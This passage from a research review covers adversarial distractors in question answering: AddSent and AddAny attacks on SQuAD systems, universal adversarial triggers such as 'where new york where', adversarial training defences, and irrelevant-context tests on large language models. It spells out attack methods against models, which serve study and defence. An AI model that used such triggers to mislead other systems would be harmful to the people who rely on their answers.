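The recurrent network followed the same pattern, falling from 81.1% to 79.9%, 68.1% and 23.2%. The damage therefore depends on which words the search selects, and the most effective ones support a rival answer.

This may also explain why common words alone did much more harm on SQuAD. A SQuAD system can choose any span of the text, so every added word is a possible wrong answer, whereas a film question has a fixed list of answers and random common words seldom favour one of them. The comparison is loose because Blohm and colleagues also ran the search for fewer passes.

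### Do the examples fool other systems?

Jia and Liang tested the examples found against each of the four systems on the other three. In the next table, the rows are the systems that the procedure targeted, and the columns are the systems that answered the questions.

| Procedure and target | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent: Match-LSTM, single | 27.3 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
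| AddSent: Match-LSTM, ensemble | 31.6 | 29.4 | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| AddSent: BiDAF, single | 32.7 | 34.8 | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| AddSent: BiDAF, ensemble | 32.7 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 34.2 |
| AddAny: Match-LSTM, single | 7.6 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
| AddAny: Match-LSTM, ensemble | 44.9 | 11.7 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| AddAny: BiDAF, single | 58.4 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 46.4 |
| AddAny: BiDAF, ensemble | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 2.7 |

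BiDAF's single version scores 4.8 on the strings AddAny found against it, but Match-LSTM's single version scores 58.4 on the same strings, only 13 points below its ordinary score. On sentences AddSent chose against the same BiDAF model, Match-LSTM scores 32.7, close to the 27.3 it gets on sentences chosen against itself.

When text made to fool one system is tested on a different one, the average score is about 36 for AddSent and 51 for AddAny. An AddAny string made for another system therefore does less harm than a randomly picked AddSent sentence, which lowers the four systems' average score to 43.4. Most of AddAny's extra power comes from weaknesses specific to the system it attacks. About a third of its effect carries over to other systems, probably because they all favor text that contains words from the question.

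AddSent has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses among at most five versions of the same sentence, so its choices for two systems will often be identical. AddAny draws new random words for each search, so two of its strings for the same question may have little in common.

AddAny also stops too early for its strings to transfer well, according to Nizar and Kobren. They trained a copy of their BERT system on the answers it gave to nonsensical questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, then ran AddAny on the copy. The copy's score fell to 9.7, but the original still scored 68.3 on the same strings. Nizar and Kobren compare this to overfitting, because the search accepts the first string that makes a wrong answer the most probable, even if the right one is a close second. When they made the search continue until none of the copy's several most probable answers overlapped with the correct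 one, the original's score fell to 42.4. That is lower than the 53.2 they got with AddSent sentences that no crowdworker had corrected. The systems therefore share more weaknesses than Jia and Liang's table suggests, but a search has to continue past the first wrong answer to find them.

### Is gibberish a fair test?

AddAny does nothing to prevent a string from happening to answer the question, but Jia and Liang checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by hand and found none where this had occurred. Few readers would mistake "land main" for the name of a theatre, though Jia and Liang did not test AddAny on people, who would have had to answer thousands of versions of each question.

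A valid test can still be a poor measure of how well a system reads. Bowman points out that if a system makes any errors at all, someone can collect a test set on which it scores zero. He considers absolute scores meaningless as measures of ability when people devised the examples while trying to make a particular system fail. AddAny automates that process, with up to 5,400 attempts per question.

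Bowman's argument does not fully undercut the result, because AddAny has to cause errors on randomly drawn questions and can only add ten words after an intact paragraph. Its success means that a few added words could turn nearly every correct answer into an error, which need not be true of every system that sometimes errs. The score of 6.7 is best read as a measure of that fragility, not of how much of the text the systems understood.

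A system's mistakes on gibberish may still reveal how it processes ordinary sentences, even if it was trained on edited Wikipedia articles and has never met such strings. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) reports that BERT and similar models remain highly confident when the input has lost its meaning, and that models trained on sentences in scrambled order do almost as well as the best models trained normally. If word order matters so little to a system, its mistakes on gibberish may come from the same processing that it applies to ordinary text.

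A string that looks like gibberish can still carry meaning for a language model. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used gradients from two models to search for unreadable strings that the models could turn back into a given sentence. They then asked five other models questions about the content of these strings. The models answered 80% correctly on average, compared with 98% for the original sentences and 54% for versions with shuffled words and inserted symbols. They found that the models ignore the irrelevant fragments and infer a meaning from the rest.

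The smaller reading systems may similarly treat AddAny's strings as damaged statements, though the search for those strings wasn't designed to preserve a meaning. The string about the theatre could pass for a damaged statement that the best example of monumental theatre was "land main". A person could reconstruct that statement too, but would trust the intact sentence in the paragraph over it. If so, AddAny exposes the same overstability as AddSent, with a less natural distractor.

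### One string for many questions

AddAny has to search again for every question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a universal adversarial trigger, a single string that would work on any input. Their white-box method starts with a string such as "the the the" and uses gradients, averaged over a batch of examples, to estimate which replacement words would most increase the probability of a chosen wrong output. Once a trigger is found, anyone can use it without access to the system.

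For SQuAD they used strings of about ten words, following Jia and Liang, and chose the wrong answer in advance. One string containing "new york", placed before the paragraph, made BiDAF answer exactly "new york" to 46.7% of all "where" questions. When "los angeles" replaced "new york", the same string succeeded 49.2% of the time, which shows that the surrounding words matter more than the answer.

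These triggers may help explain how common words can distract a system without repeating the question. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, such as "where", the triggers succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases. BiDAF evidently relied on signs that a phrase was the right type of answer, and words like "where" and "because" can provide those signs. But simple word associations don't fully explain the effect, because strings built from the words most typical of each answer type worked much less well.

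Like AddAny's strings, the triggers partly overfit the system used to find them. The "new york" trigger worked on only 5.9% of "where" questions for a version of BiDAF with different word vectors. A trigger found with two copies of BiDAF worked on 30.7%, and a shortened form, "where new york where where where", worked on 51.3%.

Simple heuristics can easily detect ungrammatical triggers, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes, and later researchers have looked for more natural ones. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that fool classifiers but look natural to people. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) had one language model propose additions to mathematics problems and tested them on another, DeepSeek V3. Three of the sentences, including a remark that cats sleep for most of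 their lives, also worked on DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons step by step. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as failed if any of the three sentences caused an error. Each sentence alone multiplied the error rate by between 1 and 2, so much of the threefold rise came from having three attempts.

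## Training reading systems on distracting sentences

Ordinary SQuAD questions rarely penalise word matching, so an obvious remedy is to add distractors to the training data. This is a form of adversarial training: training a system on altered examples so that it learns to withstand them. Jia and Liang tried it on BiDAF, and other groups took up the idea over the next three years.

### Retraining BiDAF

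In image recognition, gradient methods are fast enough to generate new adversarial examples at every step of training. AddSent and AddAny are far too slow for that, and Jia and Liang could not afford to have crowdworkers correct a sentence for every training question. They therefore ran only the automatic steps of AddSent and used the uncorrected sentences. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original and altered examples together, and another on the original examples alone for comparison.

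They tested both copies on AddSent and on a variant called AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | Trained on original data | Trained with AddSent sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
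| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retraining nearly solved the problem as measured by AddSent, and it lowered the score on ordinary questions by less than a point. On AddSentMod, it raised the score by only 4.9 points. The copy without special training scored about the same on AddSent and AddSentMod, so AddSentMod is not a harder test in itself.

Jia and Liang concluded that BiDAF had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Both habits help on the altered training data, where the distractor always comes last and any fake answer that names a person is Jeff Dean. A system can reject Jeff Dean without comparing the sentence about him with the question. BiDAF probably didn't ignore the last sentence entirely, because some ordinary paragraphs have their answer there and its score on ordinary paragraphs hardly fell.

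### Varying the position and the fake answers

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove both clues. Their procedure, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph. It also draws each fake answer at random from all SQuAD training answers of the same type, so the fake answer in one example may be the correct answer in another.

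They used a stronger version of BiDAF with word vectors from ELMo, a pretrained language model, and made distractors 20% of the training data. They tested it on ordinary questions, AddSent, AddSentMod, and two other variants, one with the distractor moved to the beginning and one with it at a random place. For each of the four adversarial tests, they counted the worst result over several versions of the distractor.

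| Training data | Original | AddSent | Distractor first | Distractor at random | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The second row shows the same result as Jia and Liang's, but on a better system. In the third row, the scores are nearly the same across the four adversarial tests, so the system's performance no longer depended on where the distractor was placed or which name it contained.

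Changing the distractor's position lowered scores more than changing the fake answers. A system trained with the distractor always last scored 79.5 on AddSent but 52.0 when the distractor came first, and training with it always first produced the reverse pattern. Training with it always in the middle gave about 74 to 75 on both tests. A system trained on the fixed list of fake answers lost only 3.7 points when the fake answers changed.

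After training with AddSentDiverse, the system still scored 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on ordinary questions. Wang and Bansal attributed part of this gap to word vectors, which place antonyms close together. They therefore added two signals to each word in the question and paragraph, marking whether the other text contained one of its synonyms or antonyms from WordNet. With ordinary training, the signals raised the AddSent score only from 42.5 to 44.6, probably because SQuAD has too few examples in which an antonym makes a sentence irrelevant. With AddSentDiverse, they raised it from 77.0 to 78.9, and the score on ordinary questions recovered to 84.5.

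Of the errors that remained on AddSent, 64% were on questions the system also got wrong without a distractor. Only a third of the wrong answers were taken from the distractor. In most of those cases, the distractor either used swapped names, which the new signals did not address, or was malformed in a way that made it actually answer the question.

Other systems lost more performance on ordinary questions when trained against distractors. *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes similar training for RoBERTa, a pretrained successor to BERT. Its F1 rose from 45.3 to 79.4 on a test derived from AddSentDiverse but fell by 2.3 points on ordinary questions.

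### Pretrained readers without special training

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested four systems before training any of them on distractors: QANet, two sizes of BERT, and Baidu's ERNIE 2.0. All but QANet are pretrained language models. The table compares their F1 scores with the 2017 average.

| System | Original | AddSent | Gap |
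|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen systems (2017) | 75.4 | 36.4 | 39.0 |
| QANet | 83.3 | 48.0 | 35.3 |
| BERT-base | 88.4 | 49.9 | 38.5 |
| BERT-large | 90.6 | 60.2 | 30.4 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 92.5 | 64.8 | 27.7 |

BERT-base scored 13 points higher than the systems of 2017 on both ordinary and AddSent questions, so the gap between the two scores hardly changed. Yeh and Chen got almost the same scores for BERT-base, 88.5 on ordinary questions and 51.0 on AddSent. In their comparison, an ensemble of FusionNet, an older design, scored 51.4 on AddSent but only 83.6 on ordinary questions. Larger models narrowed the gap, BERT-large by about a fifth and ERNIE 2.0 by about three tenths. By Bowman's figures, XLNet narrowed it by about half.

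Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, report much higher scores for DeBERTa-large, another successor to BERT, with 86.5 on AddSent and 89.1 on AddOneSent. But they evidently scored the test differently, since they also report 65.7 on AddSent for BERT-base, about 15 points more than the other two groups found.

Like Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, they appear to have averaged over every row of the published files. Suppose a system scores u on the 1,000 unaltered examples that each file seems to hold and v on the altered ones. For BERT-base this gives two equations:

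(1,000u + 2,560v) / 3,560 = 65.7

(1,000u + 787v) / 1,787 = 74.3

The solution is u ≈ 88 and v ≈ 57, and 88 matches BERT-base's usual score on ordinary questions. The same calculation for DeBERTa-large gives about 93 and 84. By this milder measure, the gap shrank from 31 points to 9 without any special training.

### Other kinds of misleading text

All of Wang and Bansal's adversarial tests used sentences built from the question by the same rules. Liu and colleagues asked whether the protection extended to text of other kinds. Besides AddSent and AddAny, they used three tests of their own:

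- a version of AddAny with a larger vocabulary
- the sentence containing the correct answer, repeated with the answer removed
- a negated sentence with a fake answer, on the pattern "A is not B"

They also proposed a defence that doesn't start from handwritten rules. It inserts ten artificial word vectors into a paragraph, each a weighted mixture of the vectors of real words:

e′ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the vector of word j, and wᵢⱼ is its weight at position i. This white-box method uses gradients to adjust the weights until the system favours an answer inside the inserted text or gives the correct one a lower probability. It then replaces each mixture with its highest-weighted word. Against ERNIE 2.0, this produced strings such as "something on not absent theory absent nor idea lighter quality". Liu and colleagues added these strings to the training data, retrained the system and repeated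 the process for up to five rounds.

The results for ERNIE 2.0 were as follows.

| Test | No special training | AddSentDiverse | Generated strings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.5 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| AddSent | 64.8 | 89.1 | 70.8 | 89.6 |
| AddAny | 68.2 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| AddAny, larger vocabulary | 68.7 | 74.7 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Answer removed | 86.8 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
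| Negated fake answer | 89.1 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 88.2 |

Training on AddSentDiverse cut the gap on AddSent from 27.7 points to 3.1, far more than pretraining had. It also helped greatly against AddAny, presumably because both kinds of distractor repeat the question's words. It helped much less when the misleading words came from a wider vocabulary. Training on generated strings brought large gains against gibberish but only six points on AddSent. Each defence worked best on text like its own training examples, and combining them gave the best average. The last two tests are weak measures of either defence because ERNIE 2.0 already did fairly well on them before the defensive training.

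Some researchers trained systems on small changes to the word vectors instead of adding text. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) tests this on BERT and attributes the higher AddSent scores mostly to better reading of ordinary paragraphs. Wu and colleagues' version raised BERT-base's score on their AddSent measure by 3.8 points and DeBERTa-large's by 0.8.

### When a reader becomes too suspicious

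If a system learns from distractors to treat every change of wording as suspect, it becomes oversensitive instead of overstable. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, measured both faults. They took meaning-changing examples from AddSent and the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, and created meaning-preserving examples by replacing words with synonyms.

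BERT-base scored 73.1 on the meaning-preserving examples after ordinary training, but only 26.4 when Zhou and colleagues trained it solely on meaning-changing examples. This is an extreme case because the training data contained no ordinary questions, and its unanswerable questions may have taught BERT to decline to answer too often. Training on a mixture of ordinary, meaning-preserving and meaning-changing examples improved BERT on both adversarial tests. After the same mixed training, an older system called Mnemonic Reader gained 27 points on meaning-changing examples but lost 3.4 on meaning-preserving ones.

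Their remedy, posterior regularisation, adjusts the system's answer probabilities by means of linguistic rules:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(C · Σₗ λₗ fₗ(x, y)) / Z

Here p is the probability the system gives to answer y for question x. Each rule fₗ measures whether the sentence containing y agrees with the question in one respect, such as names and dates, synonyms and antonyms, or verbs, and is positive for agreement and negative for conflict. The weights λₗ and C control how much the rules count, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the question asks about the 1780s and a sentence about New York mentions the 1790s, the mismatch lowers the probability of "New York". If a sentence says "TV" where the question says "television", the match raises the probability of its answer.

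When BERT was trained only on meaning-changing examples, these rules raised its score from 26.4 to 66.1 on meaning-preserving examples and from 77.8 to 86.1 on meaning-changing ones. The approach depends on other software to find the relevant words and relations. Of the 100 errors Zhou and colleagues examined, 71 arose because that software missed a word, failed to recognise a name or date, or got a relation wrong.

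### Shortcuts in multi-hop questions

Some questions require combining facts from several texts, which researchers call multi-hop reasoning. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) used distractors to test whether systems did this. They worked with HotpotQA, a dataset in which the system receives ten Wikipedia articles for each question and needs facts from two of them.

One question asks what the IFFHS, a football organisation, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A reader should learn from one article that the father is Peter Schmeichel and from another that he was voted the World's Best Goalkeeper. But only one of the ten articles supplied with the question mentions such a vote, so a system can find the answer by matching "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal found such shortcuts in 26 of 50 randomly chosen questions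 that link two articles through a shared name.

To block the shortcut, they copied the article containing the answer. In the copy, they changed the answer to something similar, such as "World's Best Defender", and replaced the names linking it to the other article, so that it described somebody else and didn't answer the question. They checked 50 examples by hand and found none in which the fake answer contradicted the real one.

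For a strong system of the time, adding four fake articles for each article containing the answer cut the share of exactly correct answers from 42.3% to 26.7%. Training on such articles raised the share to 37.7% when fake articles were present. When Jiang and Bansal also trained the system to identify the sentences that hold the evidence, it reached 44.7% with the fake articles and 45.1% without them. This training evidently discourages the shortcut because the system has to find both parts of the evidence.

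Jiang and Bansal also guarded against a new shortcut. The fake articles had randomly chosen titles that appeared nowhere else in the ten texts, so a system could have learned to reject any article whose title the others didn't mention. To prevent this, they added a genuine article mentioning each fake title. Systems trained without this precaution did equally well, so they had probably not used the shortcut.

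Plausible false evidence remained a problem for much larger models. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that four fake paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 from 91.1 to 77.0 on 250 questions.

### Testing a defence on unfamiliar distractors

AddSentMod exposed BiDAF's shortcut because it changed two features that the training data had kept constant. The number of distractors can be another such feature. *Power in Numbers* (2024) describes experiments with ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, trained with one distractor at the end of each paragraph. The model did well on that arrangement but scored below 35 when two to five distractors followed the paragraph. With distractors at the beginning, it scored below 26, worse than the same model without adversarial training. Training with four or five distractors at the end raised its score above 75 on all tests with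 distractors at the end and above 70 on most tests with them at the beginning.

A defence therefore needs testing on distractors built differently from those in its training data. Moving the same sentence or changing its fake answer is a useful first test, but Liu and colleagues' results show that a system can pass such tests and still be much weaker against text from another source.

Even a test from another source can be too easy if its examples were made for a different system. In Liu and colleagues' tests, BERT-base scored 47.8 on AddAny without retraining, but BERT scored 5.9 when Nizar and Kobren ran the search against it directly. Liu and colleagues apparently reused strings found against older systems. ERNIE 2.0's score of 92.0 after retraining therefore shows that it resisted those strings. Testing whether other strings would still fool it would require a new search against the retrained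 system.

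## Irrelevant sentences in prompts to language models

The SQuAD systems picked their answers out of a paragraph. A large language model instead writes its own answer to a prompt, a single text that may contain instructions, documents, earlier conversation and a question. Irrelevant text can get into a prompt without any adversary, for example when a search tool returns the wrong document or a user changes the subject. Many later tests therefore use distractors that, unlike AddSent's sentences, don't offer a false answer.

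### An extra sentence in arithmetic problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested language models by adding irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will turn 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24. Shi and colleagues added that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer.

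"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" (Shi et al., 2023) used templates to create 58,052 versions of 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, adding one irrelevant sentence to each version. Shi et al. checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the answers unchanged, then tested models on a random 4,000 versions. They did not select sentences for their effect on a particular model, so the test resembles AddOneSent more than AddSent.

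The main model was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family. With one worked example of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, it solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every altered version of only 6% of the original problems. This measure is even stricter than AddSent's worst-of-several score, because each problem had about 40 versions in the sample. The drop to 72.4% better reflects the typical effect of an added sentence.

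Some of that drop may come from how Shi and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and on a broader GSM8K sample the same prompt reached 60.3%. The model may have solved some of the 100 by luck, and any change of wording could make it fail on those. But selection can't explain why some sentences did more harm than others. Accuracy was 80.7% with sentences on an unrelated topic, such as someone's shoe size, and 63.1% with sentences on the problem's own topic. It was also lower when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour of a character in the problem. As with AddSent, distractors lowered accuracy more when they resembled the text around them.

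In another problem, Maria buys bars of soap that each cost $8 and last two months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence was about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With one prompting method, the model wrote that Maria buys a new bar every ten months and answered $960.

Shi and colleagues found several ways to reduce the damage without retraining the model:

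- Putting an irrelevant sentence in the worked example raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%.
- Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised it to 77.8%.
- Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer raised it to 88.1%.

For 99.7% of the altered problems, at least one of the 20 sampled solutions was correct. The model could therefore solve nearly all of these problems despite the extra sentence, but not reliably.

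### Documents, conversations and lookalike text: NoisyBench

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, extended the test well beyond arithmetic. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, adds distractors to 11 existing datasets in four areas: answering questions from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment (including social bias), and using software tools to complete tasks for an airline or a shop. It has 2,766 questions, and a model answers each of them under four conditions:

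- with no distractor
- with random documents
- with a random chat history, taken from real conversations with a chatbot
- with a "hard negative", a text that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it

The document datasets already contained hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for the reasoning and alignment questions. For example, a mathematics competition question might come with a passage about the concepts it mentions. A language model then checked that each text neither changed the correct answer nor gave it away, and Lee and colleagues discarded the 2.7% of examples that failed. AddSent used crowdworkers for this check, so there is less direct evidence for these datasets that people would still answer correctly.

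Lee and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2025. The table gives each model's average over the 11 datasets.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
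| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score falls by 9.0% of its original value with random documents, 19.6% with a random chat history and 38.3% (about 30 points) with hard negatives. It has the best score without distractors, but gpt-oss-120b does slightly better with hard negatives.

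### How the average exaggerates some of the losses

The most striking figure is the 80.6% drop of the smallest DeepSeek model, from 32.4 to 6.3. It depends heavily on the kind of average that Lee and colleagues used, the harmonic mean:

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the scores on the n datasets. A score near zero has a large reciprocal, so it can greatly lower the harmonic mean. With hard negatives, the 8B model's score on the shop's tool-use tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the other ten reciprocals add up to 0.49. Without the shop tasks, the harmonic mean falls from 41.5 to 20.3, or 51%. The ordinary average of all 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%.

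The choice of average matters less for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has no score near zero. Its ordinary average falls by 8%, 16% and 29% in the three conditions, compared with 9.0%, 19.6% and 38.3% for the harmonic mean. The losses are substantial by either measure, and the order of the three conditions is the same.

The drops in score also vary widely between tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, and from 74.8 to 25.2 on the shop tasks. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it drops only from 87.7 to 83.2. One possible reason is that a competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, while a question about documents requires the model to decide which documents to trust.

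Lee and colleagues also write that random text alone can make models behave in misaligned ways. As evidence they cite BBQ, a test of social bias, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. But their results table lists both lower scores under hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.0 on BBQ with random documents and 84.0 with random chats, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.0 and 85.0.

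Other results in the table support the claim better. Random documents lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's BBQ score from 82.0 to 54.0. On a set of questions about a model's instinct for survival, a random chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7, though DeepSeek-R1's score fell much less. Random text can shift answers on alignment tests, but the size of the effect varies widely between models and tests.

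### Longer reasoning and misplaced attention

The models in NoisyBench reason at length before they answer, but Lee and colleagues found that the extra reasoning didn't help when a prompt contained irrelevant text. The distractors most similar to the question came with both longer reasoning and lower accuracy. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so the models apparently used the extra reasoning to work out whether a similar text mattered.

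Lee and colleagues also gave the models tools, including a document retriever and a calculator. The tools raised scores on clean questions, but lowered them on questions with distractors. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model with tools tends to rely on whatever is in its context, and that a mistake in one step carries over into later ones.

They also measured how strongly Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended to distracting words in simple arithmetic problems. (Attention is how a language model draws information from earlier words.) The model attended more strongly to the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is only a correlation, since a difficult problem could cause both the error and the stronger attention to the distractor. Testing for a cause requires changing the attention and seeing whether the answers improve.

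### How "Computers are useful" makes "Berlin" less likely

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of experiment in *The Intrusion Pathway*, using white-box methods on open models. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", which a model should complete with "Berlin". They put another sentence in front of it and measured how the model's score for "Berlin" changed.

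| Text placed in front | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The scores in question are logits, the numbers from which a model computes the probability of each possible next word:

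P(w) = exp(ℓ_w) / Σᵥ exp(ℓᵥ)

Here ℓ_w is the logit of word w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Lowering a logit by 1.1 divides exp(ℓ_w) by about three, so "Berlin" becomes about a third as likely relative to any word whose logit stays the same. The longer sentence about computers makes it a tenth as likely, almost as large an effect as that of the false statement about Munich.

This result needs a different explanation from the AddSent failures, because "Computers are useful" names no city that the model could choose instead and shares no topic with the question. The logit of "Berlin" itself falls, which competition from other words wouldn't explain. If the sentence only made "computers" more likely as the next word, it would reduce the probability of "Berlin" but not its logit.

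Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the fall to a small number of attention heads. A head is a component that reads from all earlier positions in the text and adds what it finds to the vector from which the model predicts the next word. Its output is a weighted sum:

o = Σₚ αₚ vₚ

Here vₚ is what the head reads at position p, and αₚ is the attention it pays to that position. The weights add up to 1. To find the heads responsible, Kukreja and colleagues gave each one a score:

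s = average of a × max(0, d_clean − d_irrelevant)

In this formula, a is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text, and d is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct answer, measured without and with that text. A head scores high if it attends to the irrelevant text and contributes less to the correct answer when that text is present. Kukreja and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

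They then split each head's output into the part that comes from the irrelevant text and the part that comes from everything else. The irrelevant text mostly raised the scores of words such as "Computers" and had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The loss came from the other part, because the heads drew less support for "Berlin" from the question itself. The model's information about Germany was still measurable at the word "Germany", but less of it contributed to the prediction.

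For one of the five models, Qwen2.5-7B, short irrelevant sentences instead raised the score of the correct answer on average, though long irrelevant paragraphs lowered it.

### Masking ten heads

If intrusion heads cause part of the damage, stopping them from reading the irrelevant text should repair some of it. Kukreja and colleagues did this by setting the heads' attention to that text to zero. The remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If P is the part of the output that comes from the irrelevant text and U is the rest, the output changes from P + U to

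U / (1 − a)

For a head that put 20% of its attention on the irrelevant text, the mask removes the distracting content, P, and makes everything else, including what the head draws from the question, 1.25 times as strong.

Kukreja and colleagues used simple factual questions to choose about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, leaving out heads important for retrieving useful information from the context. They then masked the same heads on four other tasks: two sets of arithmetic problems with irrelevant content, including Shi and colleagues' set, and two sets of questions with irrelevant texts added, one about Wikipedia articles and the other about medical abstracts. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Pythia 6.9B. On average, masking recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the distractors.

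On Shi and colleagues' problems, Mistral solved 66% without distractors, 38% with them and 51% with the mask. It regained 13 of the 28 lost points, or 46%. Llama regained 71%, and the average of the two models is the arithmetic result of 58.5%. On the medical questions, recovery was 63.3% in the main results but 45.3% in a comparison limited to conditions in which Kukreja and colleagues had run every method. Using the lower figure would make the overall average about 52%. The mask evidently recovers around half of the loss, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

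Masking 20 heads recovered only 30.5%, because the larger set included heads that the models also need for reading useful text. Replacing the whole vector at the last position with the one from a run without distractors recovered 97.6%. This isn't a practical defence, because anyone who has the clean prompt could use that prompt directly.

The mask also doesn't distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text, so somebody has to mark which part of the prompt the heads should not attend to. When a prompt contained both a useful sentence and an irrelevant one, masking all of it made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models. Masking also hurt Pythia on the medical questions, where one extra abstract happened to raise accuracy from 62% to 66% and the mask then lowered it to 57%. The experiments are still good evidence about the cause, because changing what a few heads attended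 to changed the answers. However, all the models have eight billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may work differently.

### Rewarding the use of relevant evidence

Training can teach a model which text in a prompt to use without anyone marking the relevant parts. Lee and colleagues compared several training methods on data that contained random and lookalike distractors, including supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones.

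The paper's own method, RARE, adds a second reward. While reasoning, the model has to copy or paraphrase the useful part of its context and put it between two special markers. A separate model compares this passage with the reference material and gives a reward if they match. A reward for the final answer alone would be the same whether the model used the right evidence, remembered the answer or guessed it.

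The table gives the harmonic means with hard negatives.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on examples | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |

The reward for evidence adds about two points for every model. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement comes from the ordinary reward for correct answers. The 8B model's scores again depend on the near-zero result for shop tasks, but its ordinary average also rises, from 26.8 to 42.4. Before any training, the model scored 48.5 without distractors. Lee and colleagues report that RARE also helped on clean questions, so some of these gains probably reflect better general performance.

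Fine-tuning on examples made both Qwen models worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases abilities the model already had.

### Fine-tuning against competing tasks

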